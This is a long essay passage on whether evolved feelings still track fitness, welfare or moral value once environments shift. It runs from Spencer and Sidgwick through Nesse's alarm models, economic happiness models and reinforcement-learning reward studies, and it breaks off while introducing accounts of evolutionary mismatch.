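# Evolved feelings as guides to value when the environment changes

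## What it means for a feeling to track value

According to evolutionary accounts of pleasure, pain and mood, natural selection shaped these feelings because they drove animals towards what helped them survive and reproduce, and away from what harmed them. Most of that selection took place in environments very unlike today's. Biology, psychology and moral philosophy all bear on whether the feelings still indicate what is good for the people who have them. The question now also matters in practice, because an AI developer can design a system to improve people's reports of how they feel.

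Sweetness is a simple example. Sugar gives an animal energy, and fruit gains sugar as it ripens, so the animal gets its largest reward when the seeds are ready to leave the parent tree (Poirier, Luzardo and colleagues, 2026, *Which Fruit Traits Correlate Reliably With Sugar Content*). Sweet things in nature are also rarely poisonous, according to *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006), so a sweet taste indicated safety as well as calories. Most newborn mammals, including human babies, already prefer sweet tastes, and *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) cites their facial expressions and sucking as evidence.

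Confectioners can make food taste sweet without using fruit. Britain rationed sugar until September 1953. *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the average adult ate 41 grams a day in the first quarter of that year and about 80 grams by the third quarter of 1954. The study compared 63,433 people born in Britain around that time. Those who had lived under rationing in the womb and for one to two years afterwards developed cardiovascular disease in later life at a rate about a fifth lower than those who never had. This natural experiment on early diet did not measure pleasure, but it gives some idea of how much more of a pleasant food people eat once they can get it, and a reason to think that part of the extra did harm. Antifreeze is a starker example. Its main ingredient, ethylene glycol, is both sweet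 and poisonous, and it accounts for a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs.

*Affect* covers all felt states that are pleasant or unpleasant, including pains, emotions, moods and pleasures such as that of a sweet taste. The *valence* of such a state is its pleasantness or unpleasantness. *Fitness* is the expected contribution of an organism's traits to later generations. A liking for ripe fruit raised the fitness of a foraging ape if apes with that liking left more descendants on average. *Welfare* is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A *proxy* is a signal that stands in for a target because the two went together where the signal formed, as sweetness and usable energy did. An *environmental shift* is a change in conditions that can break a correlation that a proxy relied on, such as the introduction of refined sugar or sweet-tasting antifreeze.

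To *track* something is to vary reliably with it across a stated range of conditions, and the range matters as much as the correlation. Poirier and colleagues measured the colour, smell, hardness and sugar content of bananas, mangoes and black currants over sixteen days. Bananas gave off more odour as they grew sweeter but currants gave off less, so an animal that learnt to judge sweetness by smell on one of these fruits would choose badly on the other. Even for bananas the range is limited, because their sugar began to fall after the tenth day and the researchers left the later, overripe days out of their analysis. The claim that pleasure tracks value is likewise incomplete until someone specifies the kind of value and the conditions.

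### From ancestral fitness to an objective

Several steps separate the conditions that selected a feeling from its present use as evidence. In ancestral environments, cues such as a sweet taste accompanied things that raised fitness, and the nervous system evolved to respond to those cues with feelings. A person can report a feeling in words or as a number on a scale, and an institution or an AI developer can adopt such reports as an objective. The connection between ancestral fitness and that objective can fail at any of these steps.

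In confectionery and antifreeze, sweetness is no longer a reliable sign that eating something benefits fitness. The tongue still detects sweetness and the taste still gives pleasure, but the substance producing it has changed.

A cue can fail to produce its usual feeling even when the environment has not changed. People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand and feel nothing unpleasant. People with pain asymbolia still feel the sensory part of a pain, but it does not bother them. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch follows an analysis on which these patients have the sensation without its affective component, or valence.

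A person's report of a feeling can mislead even when the feeling itself is a good guide to value. A patient may tell her doctor out of politeness that she is fine, and two people in much the same mood may choose different numbers on a rating scale because they understand the scale differently.

The last link, between report and objective, becomes less reliable as soon as anyone gains from a high score. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) argues that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, who then have reason to raise it by whatever means are easiest. It also points out that a proxy can include only what people know in time. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they have to decide without knowing. Similarly, someone who rates her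 day this evening doesn't yet know how today's choices will turn out.

It is worth keeping these failures apart because they call for different repairs. Franker answers to surveys would do nothing about antifreeze.

### Fitness, welfare and moral value

A feeling can track fitness without tracking welfare, or the reverse. The Britons in the rationing study were in their fifties when researchers began to follow their health. Heart disease at that age or later seriously reduces welfare, but it may reduce fitness only slightly, because most people who will have children have had them by then. A taste for sugar could therefore continue to serve fitness tolerably well while serving welfare badly. The pleasure of listening to music may add to welfare without changing how many descendants a person has.

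A feeling might also track moral value, which is distinct from the welfare of the person who has the feeling. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, whether it is good for the giver is an open question. One can also hold that a sadist's enjoyment adds something to the sadist's own welfare and still condemn the act that produced it. A feeling that tracked its owner's welfare perfectly might therefore be a very poor guide to how to treat other people.

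What it takes to track welfare depends on what welfare is. The standard three-way division of theories of welfare comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984).

Hedonism, a disputed theory, holds that welfare consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. If hedonism is true, the pleasure of eating a sweet is itself a small part of welfare, but it may not indicate the pleasure and pain that will follow.

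According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, whether or not getting it feels like anything. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but produces an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning, with the supply guaranteed. A theory that only adds up fulfilled desires implies that the addict is better off. Parfit found this implausible, so he preferred versions that count only people's desires about their lives as a whole.

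Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The lists commonly include knowledge, friendship and the development of one's abilities, and they can also include pleasure. On these theories, feelings make up at most part of welfare, and they are evidence about the rest, which may or may not be reliable.

### Spencer's argument from survival

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued at length that pleasure tracks benefit. In Chapter VI of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he repeats an argument from his earlier *Principles of Psychology* as part of a larger plan to find a scientific basis for right and wrong. He holds that pains are "the correlatives of actions injurious to the organism" and that pleasures are the correlatives of actions that promote its welfare.

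Spencer defines pleasure as a feeling that a creature seeks to bring into consciousness and keep there, and pain as one that it seeks to get out and keep out. A species whose members enjoyed what injured them and suffered from what did them good would soon disappear, because they would persist in the injurious acts and avoid the beneficial ones. The surviving species must therefore be those in which, "on the average", agreeable feelings went with activities that maintain life. Among these, the ones with the best match between feeling and benefit would have the most survivors, so the match should improve over time.

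Spencer thinks organisms acted in ways that benefited them before they had feelings. For example, roots grow towards moisture, and a Venus flytrap stays closed around animal matter but not around other things. He reasons that when consciousness began to accompany eating, the feeling must have prompted the creature to continue, since a creature with the opposite feeling would have stopped eating.

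Spencer also claims that pleasure benefits the body directly, and that every pleasure "raises the tide of life". He cites an experiment by the physiologist Claude Bernard on a dog whose bile duct emptied outside the body. The bile flowed normally while Bernard petted the dog and stopped when he spoke to it angrily. Spencer adds that people with weak digestion can manage a large dinner in cheerful company. Most of his evidence is anecdotal, and a feeling can be a good indicator without benefiting the body, just as a fuel gauge can be accurate without filling the tank. But if pleasure did generally benefit the body, we would have a reason to value pleasant feelings for their effects even where they no longer indicated anything.

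Spencer expected readers to object that drunkards and gamblers are harmed by what they enjoy, while a worker can carry on through weariness to good effect. He replied that an immediate pleasure can prevent larger ones later, so the mistake lies in counting only the immediate ones. He also argued that whenever a species' way of life changes, its feelings no longer fully match its needs until they readjust or the species dies out. For humans the change has been unusually great, from small wandering groups to vast settled societies. It has also been contradictory, because war between societies continued alongside peaceful exchange within them, and human nature could adapt fully to neither. Spencer thought the sensations that govern eating, breathing and warmth still guide people fairly well, but the emotions are badly adjusted. He was confident that adaptation would continue until completely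 right actions were also immediately pleasant.

Spencer's account is an early theory of environmental shift, but its optimistic half does not follow from the rest. Sweetness is one of the bodily sensations he trusted, yet refined sugar easily makes it misleading. A misleading pleasure can also persist without destroying the species. Selection corrects a feeling only to the extent that the people it misleads leave fewer descendants, and a heart attack at sixty-five seldom reduces their number. Spencer also measured benefit by the length and fullness of life, which is not the same as fitness. For example, selection has maintained a life cycle in which Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn.

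### Sidgwick's reply

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined Spencer's deduction that evolution had tied happiness to self-preservation. He asked whether a person seeking happiness could therefore aim at self-preservation instead of making uncertain comparisons between pleasures. He concluded that the deduction did not justify this, though he granted that it had other uses.

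Sidgwick's first objection concerns the words "on the average". A tendency to enjoy harmful things handicaps a species, but if the tendency is limited, other advantages may outweigh it and the species will survive with the tendency still present. Spencer had admitted that civilised people have been in this position throughout recorded history. Sidgwick mentions the familiar facts that people enjoy unhealthy habits and find the rules of health irksome.

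Sidgwick then argues that evolutionary theory allows for a nervous system keenly susceptible to pleasures that don't help preserve life, as long as something else keeps its owner alive. For people of leisure, private property does this by securing their food, clothing and shelter. He knew of no evidence that a cultivated person with many intense pleasures lives longer than someone with a dull routine and intervals of mild enjoyment. Someone who aimed only at preservation would therefore have no reason to prefer the cultivated life, and might be much less happy as a result.

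A defender of Spencer could say that the proper aim is a fuller life rather than a longer one. Sidgwick answers that an intense life contains intense pains, and that a hard struggle with a doubtful outcome can be intense while being neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Variety of activity does seem to help, but so does long concentration on one thing, and only experience shows a particular person the right balance.

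He also rejects the argument that people should trust their instincts because they store up ancestral experience of pleasure and pain. Natural selection favors impulses that preserve the race, and these need not please the individual. Even if instinct had some value as a guide to pleasure, people could learn when to follow it only by comparing the results of following it with the results of overriding it. He concludes that there is "no scientific short-cut" to finding the means of happiness.

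These points remove most of the practical use of the correlation that Spencer deduced, though they do not refute it. The correlation is an average over the history of a species. To tell whether a particular pleasure goes with anything good under the conditions of a particular life, we need evidence about that pleasure and those conditions.

### Whether feelings affect behaviour

Spencer's argument assumes that feelings affect behaviour. Selection acts on what animals do, so it can favour a match between feelings and benefits only if feelings influence what animals do. William James made this point in 1890 when arguing against epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious feelings have no physical effects. He wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocation would live for four or five minutes if the pleasure were strong enough to make it put its head under water. But if pleasures and pains had no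 effects, burning could feel delightful and breathing agonizing without changing how the animal behaved. Since feelings mostly do match benefits, James took the match as evidence that feelings have effects. Spencer had bypassed the difficulty by defining pleasure as a feeling that a creature seeks, which rules out pleasures that don't influence behaviour.

Mørch restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation of why pain goes with suffocation, hunger and burns, and pleasure with air, food and rest. If feelings have no effects, as epiphenomenalism holds, natural selection gives no reason to expect this arrangement over a reversed or scrambled one. She distinguishes this argument from Karl Popper's simpler one that a useless mind could not have evolved, which fails because useless traits do evolve as by-products of useful ones. The version she takes from James avoids that objection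 because it concerns why particular feelings go with particular events.

Mørch discusses two critics, William Robinson and Joseph Corabi, who deny that giving feelings effects is enough to explain why pain goes with avoidance. Pain could have had effects and still have caused approach instead. Adding a law that pain causes avoidance doesn't help, they argue, because an epiphenomenalist, who holds that feelings have no effects, can add a law that pain accompanies whatever brain states cause avoidance, and that explains just as much. Mørch accepts this as a criticism of the standard theories of mind. She proposes instead the phenomenal powers view, on which pain makes a subject try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, with no separate law connecting the feeling to the avoidance.

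To support this claim, Mørch imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it. After being cured, Maya steps on a nail. Mørch argues that Maya could tell from this one experience that she and anyone else would try to avoid such a feeling, unless some other motive interfered, as when people clean their wounds despite the pain. On the analysis of asymbolia as pain without its affective part, patients lack the component that motivates avoidance, so their indifference to pain would not be a counterexample.

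Mørch's argument relies heavily on the judgement that nobody can conceive of pain attracting a person purely by how it feels. An opponent can attribute this to a strong association between pain and avoidance, whether learnt or innate. Mørch replies that people can easily imagine pain without avoidance if they suppose that something other than how pain feels causes the person's behaviour. A mere association should prevent them from imagining this too. Readers who do not share the intuition will probably remain unconvinced.

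Spencer's thesis can hold whether feelings move animals or only accompany the brain states that do. In the second case, a fixed law connecting feelings to those brain states would still let selection match feelings to benefits, but that law would itself be luck. Either way, selection could refine the match only where it affected survival and reproduction. James noticed that the exceptions to the rule involve experiences that are either not vital or not universal, such as drunkenness. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if all the rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or be able to drink it without harm. Refined sugar has been nearly that abundant for far too few generations to have had either effect.

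## Why natural selection would favour useful feelings over accurate ones

Spencer expected selection to keep improving the match between feeling and benefit. In more recent models, what an animal can detect and feel is limited, and selection favours the pattern of feelings that leaves the most descendants within those limits. That pattern often misrepresents the animal's situation systematically. Fear can be useful even when almost every fright is a false alarm, and happiness can guide choices well even if its average level is the same in a rich place as in a poor one.

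In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) argue that selection works through feelings about things like food and warmth, even though only descendants count, because offspring arrive too rarely for an individual to learn from them. They imagine two ways of life. The better one produces two offspring with probability two thirds and otherwise one, and the worse one reverses those odds. Someone who tried each once and kept whichever produced more, tossing a coin after a tie, would settle on the worse one a third of the time. An inherited liking for the better one avoids this mistake because it draws on the experience of many generations.

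Selection cannot fix the right behaviour in advance, because the right behaviour depends on local facts such as which tree is in fruit this week. A feeling that rewards finding fruit leaves the animal to work out where to look. Economists compare this with an owner who cannot watch a manager work and therefore pays for results. Selection has no aims, so the comparison is shorthand for the fact that animals whose feelings motivated them better left more descendants.

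### Alarms that are usually false

Fear, nausea and pain use up energy and time, but they usually do far less harm than the attacks, poisonings and injuries they help to prevent. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses this difference in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) to explain why such feelings are so common when nothing is wrong.

Suppose an impala hears a noise behind a bush. Running away costs C whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and H, the harm from an attack, if there is. If the probability of a lion is p, staying costs p × H on average. Assuming that flight gives complete protection, running is the cheaper choice whenever

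p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

The impala does not have to calculate anything if its nervous system reacts to noises above roughly the right loudness.

Nesse puts the energy an impala uses in fleeing at 300 kilocalories and the harm from a lion's attack at 300,000, so the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. If it hears a thousand noises that each carry exactly that chance, running from all of them uses 300,000 kilocalories, which equals the harm from the one attack that running prevents on average. The impala therefore breaks even with 999 false alarms for every real one. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast.

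The figure of 999 applies to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises come from lions more often, so the share of false alarms among all the impala's flights is lower, and it depends on how common lions are. Nesse calculates this share by assuming that the loudness of harmless noises and the loudness of lions follow bell curves of the same width, with the lions' curve centred two standard deviations higher. He gives results for when lions cause half of all noises and when they cause a tenth. The last row below applies the same method to a much rarer threat.

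| Noises made by lions | Harmless noises that cause flight | Lions missed | Flights that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 4 in a million | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.04% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 16% | 99.5% |

As lions become rarer, the best threshold rises and the impala ignores more noises. A larger share of its flights are still false alarms, because almost all the noises it hears are now harmless. In the last row, it also misses about one lion in six, even with the best threshold for its hearing. Sharper hearing would reduce the share of false alarms. When Nesse doubles the distance between the two curves, that share falls from 89% to 65% if lions cause a tenth of the noises.

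These are the best thresholds for each level of danger, but an animal may keep its old threshold after the environment changes. If lions used to cause a tenth of noises and now cause a thousandth, the impala with its old threshold still runs from 91% of harmless noises, when 16% would be best. The combined harm from flights and attacks is then nearly three times what it would be with the best threshold.

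Animals adjust their thresholds to some extent. Repeated exposure to a cue that brings no harm usually weakens the response, and therapists rely on this when they treat phobias by exposure. But Nesse points out that thresholds can also fall when there is no real danger. People who have a panic attack often react as if they had met a predator, which lowers their threshold and makes the next attack easier to trigger. Some then stop leaving the house, which modern life makes possible, so they never learn that the street is safe. City dwellers who fear snakes similarly get few chances to learn which ones are harmless.

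If the principle is right, much fear and pain is normal and unpleasant but useless on the occasion when it occurs. Such fear tracks the chance of danger, weighted by the harm that ignoring it could cause, so it does not show that something bad is happening. Nesse concludes that doctors can often relieve such feelings safely, but warns that the rare exceptions can be serious, such as pneumonia in a patient whose cough was suppressed after surgery. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety. Knowing that no lions live in the city is information of this kind, though it may do little to calm someone who is already afraid.

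The calorie figures are only illustrations. Nesse looked for measurements of how dangerous and harmless cues are distributed, but found none for any biological alarm.

The prediction about base rates also has a problem. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) point out in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that the standard calculation treats each decision as if it were the only one. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy per time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it reproduces on reaching ten units. As predators become more common, the best policy is to require a stronger signal before fleeing, which is the opposite of the standard result. This is because an animal that hides today has to forage tomorrow, when it will be hungrier and the danger will be just as great.

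The standard prediction returns if the danger is likely to pass soon, or if hiding does not drain the animal's reserves. When Trimmer and colleagues add a constant risk of death from other causes, the animal should be most wary at intermediate levels of danger. The inequality still applies to each decision, but C and H now change with the level of danger because they depend on the animal's future prospects. On this model, the captive animals that react most fearfully to an ambiguous signal may be the ones whose surroundings seem safest to them, so welfare researchers could be wrong to assume that these animals feel most threatened in their daily lives.

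### Happiness on a limited scale

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2004), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, apply similar reasoning to happiness in general, by which they mean all positive and negative feelings. They assume that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which they set at 0 and 1. They also assume that people make small errors when they compare the happiness that different actions would bring, so they may choose the worse of two actions that feel nearly alike.

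Selection favours using the range of happiness where it makes the most difference to choices, because feelings have a ceiling and people make errors in comparing them. Either limit would matter little by itself. Without a ceiling, every extra fruit could feel so much better than the last that people would notice the difference despite their errors. If people never made errors, even the faintest difference in feeling would be enough to guide them.

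Rayo and Becker work out which happiness function best motivates a person to search well. A person's output, such as the fruit they collect in a day, depends partly on how well they search and partly on luck. Luck follows a single-peaked distribution, so results near the average are the most common. If the person searches slightly less well, the whole distribution shifts down, making every result below the old average more likely and every result above it less likely. The strongest deterrent to searching badly therefore gives minimum happiness to results below that average and maximum happiness to those above it. This makes the best happiness function a single jump from 0 to 1 at the output the person would expect from searching well. That expected output is the *reference point*, the level against which an outcome feels good or bad.

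A forager might expect 10 fruits a day and feel happy when she finds at least that many. Her daily haul follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 fruits. If she searches well, she averages 10 and has a 50% chance of being happy. If she searches carelessly and averages 8, that chance falls to 31%, a loss of 19 points. If her happiness instead rose evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 50 fruits, the same carelessness would lower it from 0.20 to 0.16. That is a loss of only 4 points, which she might not notice if she judges feelings imprecisely.

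Now she moves to a valley where a good search yields 40 fruits on average. With her reference point still at 10, practically every day is a success and her happiness stays at its maximum. A poor search that averages 30 makes her just as happy, so her feelings no longer give her any reason to search well. Once her reference point rises to 40, a good search again succeeds half the time, while a search that averages 30 succeeds on fewer than 1 day in 100. Her feelings again give her a reason to search well, and her average happiness is back at 0.5, where it was when she lived on 10 fruits a day.

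Rayo and Becker explain hedonic adaptation, the fading of a feeling when the conditions that caused it persist, as a shift in the reference point against which output is judged. How fast the reference point should move depends on how well past output predicts present output. In their simplest case, changes in output are permanent, so yesterday's output is the best predictor of today's and the reference point moves in a single step. Measured adaptation to real-life events is slower and often incomplete.

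In the model, happiness tracks whether a person has done better or worse than expected under present conditions. It is good evidence of how well today's search went, but no evidence of which valley is better to live in. Someone who compared the average happiness of the two populations would conclude that the move had not benefited the forager, which is wrong if food matters to welfare. A hedonist could accept the conclusion, provided that hunger and illness were no more common in the poorer valley. The model cannot represent a persistent pain that does not adjust with other feelings, because Rayo and Becker use a single measure of output to cover food, health, sex and the wellbeing of friends and family.

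Other people's results also help set the reference point. If a drought cuts everyone's harvest to about 4 fruits, a forager who finds 6 has searched well, and comparing her with her neighbours removes the effect of the drought. Rayo and Becker use this to explain envy in evolutionary terms, arguing that a neighbour's success hurts because it shows what was possible. They do not expect the same effect between people whose interests coincide, such as close family.

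When Rayo and Becker combine comparison with habit, envy also fades. Suppose a forager and her neighbours each collect 10 fruits, and then the neighbours permanently rise to 20 while she stays at 10. Her reference point is her own previous output plus the neighbours' latest gain, so it jumps to 20 and she is unhappy. In the next period the neighbours gain nothing more, so her reference point returns to 10. Rayo and Becker argue that this fits three patterns in income research: a rise in one person's income has little lasting effect on happiness, a rise in everyone's income does not lower happiness in the long run, and a rise in other people's income hurts at first. Their argument is indirect because they infer from these patterns that envy fades, without following anyone whose neighbours became rich.

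Nobody's happiness jumps between two values as the basic model requires. The jump arises partly because the model assumes that feelings within the limits do no harm, and Rayo and Becker expect a smoother function if extreme feelings strain the body. Robson and Robalino develop a version with many small steps, which they compare to a voltmeter with several ranges, where a needle at the top of the scale doesn't show the exact voltage.

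In their version, a person has to pick the larger of two rewards but can perceive only which of several intervals each one falls into. If both fall into the same interval, the person guesses. To minimise mistakes, a reward should be equally likely to fall into any of the intervals, so the intervals should be narrow where rewards are common. With nine dividing lines, the person then picks the smaller reward 5% of the time. Robson and Robalino suppose that the lines move by a simple rule in which each reward that lands in an interval brings that interval's edges slightly closer together.

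The simulation ran for 100,000 periods. For the first 20,000, rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After that they were concentrated near the top, which raised the average from 0.5 to about 0.83. If the lines had not moved, the error rate would have risen to about 14%. Average utility, the signal that guides choice, rose sharply after the change and then sank to its original level as the lines moved, even though rewards stayed permanently higher.

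The same rule produces a preference for rising rewards. When rewards rise steadily, the lines lag slightly behind, so the average reward keeps feeling good. The reverse happens when rewards fall steadily. A person whose income is rising could therefore be happier than someone on a steady income for as long as the rise continues, but would not become any happier over time. Someone whose high income had slowly fallen might feel worse than a poorer person whose income was slowly rising.

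### Why the feeling that guides a choice may not arrive

If the forager will be equally happy in either valley once she has adjusted, her future happiness gives her no reason to make the journey. An ancestor who foresaw this and stayed at home would have eaten a quarter as much fruit as one who went.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, distinguish *decision utility*, the happiness a person expects from an option and uses to choose, from *experienced utility*, the happiness the person gets afterwards. They argue that selection would make the two differ, so that people choose as if their reference point were not going to move.

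In 1998, the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman studied students in Michigan and California. The two groups reported similar life satisfaction, but the Michigan students predicted that people in California would be considerably more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion and treated it as a mistake that could lead people to make bad decisions about where to live.

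In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes two choices, for example whether to move to California and then how much time to spend surfing. Luck affects both results, and the first carries over into the second period, as good health or a good job would. Happiness again lies between 0 and 1, and people cannot reliably tell apart options with nearly the same expected happiness.

As in Rayo and Becker's model, the best happiness function in each period jumps at a particular level of total fitness. Before the first choice, the jump should be at the total expected from the best pair of choices, so that a bad first choice looks unattractive. By the second period, the result of the first choice is known and cannot be changed. The jump should now be at the total the person can expect given that result, so that happiness depends on what is still undecided.

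Suppose someone in Michigan imagines finding an excellent job in California and having slightly disappointing weather. Together these exceed the person's current expectations, so the prospect feels like a success. After the move, the person comes to expect the good job, and how they feel depends only on the disappointing weather. The error can also go the other way. Someone who expects to be miserable in a dull town may be pleasantly surprised, because they soon get used to the dullness. On average, very good and very bad prospects both turn out to be less extreme than they seemed.

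Correctly foreseeing future happiness would remove the incentive to make a good first choice. In the simplest case, the best second choice adds the same amount of fitness whatever the first choice was. Expected happiness in the second period is then exactly one half after every first choice, so a person who knew this would have no reason to prefer one first choice over another.

In other cases foresight distorts the choice. Robson and Samuelson give the example of an investment of size x, between 0 and 1, that lowers fitness by x² now and raises it by 2x later if the person uses the investment well. If the early loss carries over in full, so that it counts twice, total fitness is 2x − 2x². The best investment is one half, which yields a total of 0.5. Someone who knew that their feelings would adjust to the early loss would ignore that loss and invest the maximum, for a total of 0. Robson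 and Samuelson describe such people as excessively patient, since they care only about what their expectations have not yet absorbed.

Schkade and Kahneman's findings fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people asked about California think about the weather and forget how little of daily life depends on it. The study compared residents of two places and did not follow people who moved, so it cannot show whether anyone's reference point changed.

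Whether the illusion is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Robson and Samuelson show that, in their model, replacing decision utility with accurate forecasts of experienced utility can only reduce fitness. They admit that people have no duty to maximise fitness, but see little reason to treat experienced utility as the right measure of welfare. A hedonist would disagree, and would say that someone who leaves close friends for a sunnier city and ends up no happier than before has gained nothing from the decision, even if a similar illusion once led foragers to richer valleys.

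### Simulations of designed rewards

Computer scientists have tested related ideas with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. It need not involve any feeling, but it guides what the program learns to do, which is the role these models give to pleasure and pain.

Designers of learning agents usually reward the result they want. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the reward from the desired result. They gave agents many different reward functions, ran each agent for a fixed lifetime, and scored it by a separate measure of fitness. The *optimal reward function* was the one whose agents achieved the highest fitness, regardless of what it rewarded.

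One of their test environments was a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness depended only on how often the agent was not hungry, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The best reward functions distinguished between being thirsty and not being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Agents rewarded only for fitness did worse because they had to discover the value of water through its delayed effect on eating. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a later study that used simulated evolution to find rewards in the same kind of world. It identifies three situations where such a search is especially useful, and human ancestors faced all of them: agents may face many different environments, the environment changes during their lives, and their lives are short.

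Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation and comparison would also help an agent learn. Their agents received a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the objective reward, r, which measures success at the task;
- r minus the reward the agent had come to expect from that action in that situation;
- r minus a fixed aspiration level, which the designer chose.

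The expectation changes as the agent learns, so the second quantity produces habituation. The third produces comparison with a standard. Dubey and colleagues searched over the three weights and the aspiration level, and judged each combination only by the total objective reward its agents collected over their lifetimes. They used the weighted sum itself as a measure of an agent's momentary happiness.

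Agents whose rewards included expectation and comparison learned faster and collected substantially more objective reward than standard agents in many different environments, but they were less happy. Comparison helped by making the agents explore. Suppose every action starts with a value of zero, and most squares on the grid are empty. A standard agent gets zero from an empty square and has no reason to go elsewhere. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.1 gets minus 0.1, so it now values that square less than those it has not tried. Expectations added the most benefit where rewards were scarce or the environment kept changing.

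The same agents did badly when their aspirations were too high. They also struggled when many options were nearly alike, and remained permanently dissatisfied without performing any better. Dubey and colleagues suggest a possible connection with depression and overconsumption in people, but agents in a small artificial world provide only an analogy. The successful agents were also less happy partly because of how happiness was defined. The definition subtracted expectations and aspirations, so an agent with high aspirations would score lower for the same success.

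Dubey and colleagues' simulations show that a learner can succeed at a task because its internal reward is a distorted measure of success. Their results differ from Rayo and Becker's on how happy a well-designed creature would be. In Rayo and Becker's model, average happiness stays in the middle of its range, but the model has no neutral point, so an ordinary day at 0.5 might be mildly pleasant or mildly unpleasant. If rewards are a fair stand-in for feelings, the successful agents in the simulations often experienced something closer to chronic disappointment.

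### What the models assume

All of these models depend on the limits they build in. Robson and Samuelson offer some support for a ceiling on pleasure, citing experiments in which stronger electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres eventually stopped producing a stronger response. But a ceiling can evolve. In Rayo and Becker's model, a wider range of happiness would always help, so selection should have pushed the limits outwards, and they assume that some limits remain.

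It is also uncertain whether a signal that guides choice is a feeling. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which two monkeys received unexpected amounts of juice. The firing of their dopamine neurons closely followed the value of the juice to each monkey, as inferred from its choices. This is good evidence for a measurable signal of value in the brain but weaker evidence about pleasure, because researchers disagree about whether dopamine mainly drives learning or wanting, and other brain chemicals seem more closely involved in enjoyment. Robson and Robalino themselves call the interpretation of utility as pleasure tentative.

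Rayo and Becker built their model to explain habituation and envy, so its fit with the known facts is less impressive than it looks. They cite earlier work that explains habituation differently, suggesting that it protects the body from the strain of prolonged strong feelings, or stops people from wasting effort on things they cannot change. If the first suggestion is right, a reference point would move even if this did nothing to improve choices.

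The largest assumption is that selection reached the best available design. Nesse openly treats this as a working method, in which researchers suppose that a trait is close to optimal and see whether the predictions hold. Biologists call this the phenotypic gambit. Rayo and Becker study only the end point of evolution, in the environment of ancestral hunter-gatherers. Robson and Samuelson state conditions under which the fittest type would take over a population. Mutation must supply a wide enough variety of happiness functions, and the fitness of each must not depend on how common the others are. The second condition is doubtful for feelings about status, because the benefit of striving for rank depends on how hard others strive.

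Most of the simulations make a similar assumption, because a designer searches through candidate reward functions and keeps the best. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without such a designer. Its agents hunt for food in a simple physical world, and each inherits its reward function from a parent, with mutations. Births and deaths depend on an agent's age and energy, so a reward function spreads only if the agents that have it survive and reproduce. Rewards for eating evolved reliably from random starting points. Some populations also evolved a slight penalty for moving, as one would expect when movement uses energy, while others evolved a strong reward for moving, which could make them too active to forage efficiently.

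## Evolutionary mismatch and human happiness

Feelings that natural selection shaped for foraging life may serve people badly in a city of strangers. An *evolutionary mismatch* occurs when a change in environment makes a trait do worse than it did where selection favored it. Some psychologists and biologists think mismatch causes much of today's anxiety, loneliness and depression. Yet people in the richest countries report some of the highest life satisfaction in the world. Whether this finding conflicts with the mismatch explanation depends on what counts as a mismatch and what evidence would establish one.

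### Three accounts of mismatch

Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by crawling towards the light reflected off the water. Where people have built houses behind the beach, the hatchlings crawl inland towards the lamps and die. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe such cases in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* in terms of an ancestral environment (E1), a new environment (E2) and a trait (T). A mismatch exists when T has a harmful effect in E2 that it did not have in E1. The trait need not have been useful in E1. Some island birds have no fear of mammals, possibly because mutations that weakened their fear did no harm while the island had no predators. Once predators arrive, this fearlessness can wipe the birds out.

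Elisabeth Lloyd, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober circulated this scheme for more than a decade before a journal published it, and other philosophers proposed alternatives in the meantime. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas 2016) defines mismatch by function. A trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it, and a mismatch is any change in the environment that stops or impairs that effect, whether or not the animal suffers. For example, a mouse in a house without cats has no use for its escape mechanism. Cofnas counts this as a mismatch, although it is good for the mouse. Similarly, he says that if depression evolved to make people withdraw from hopeless goals, a world that never triggered it would still be a good one, other things being equal.

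Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, compares the actual environment with the best possible one instead of the ancestral one. An organism is mismatched to the extent that its fitness falls short of the highest it could reach anywhere. The three accounts disagree about quite ordinary cases:

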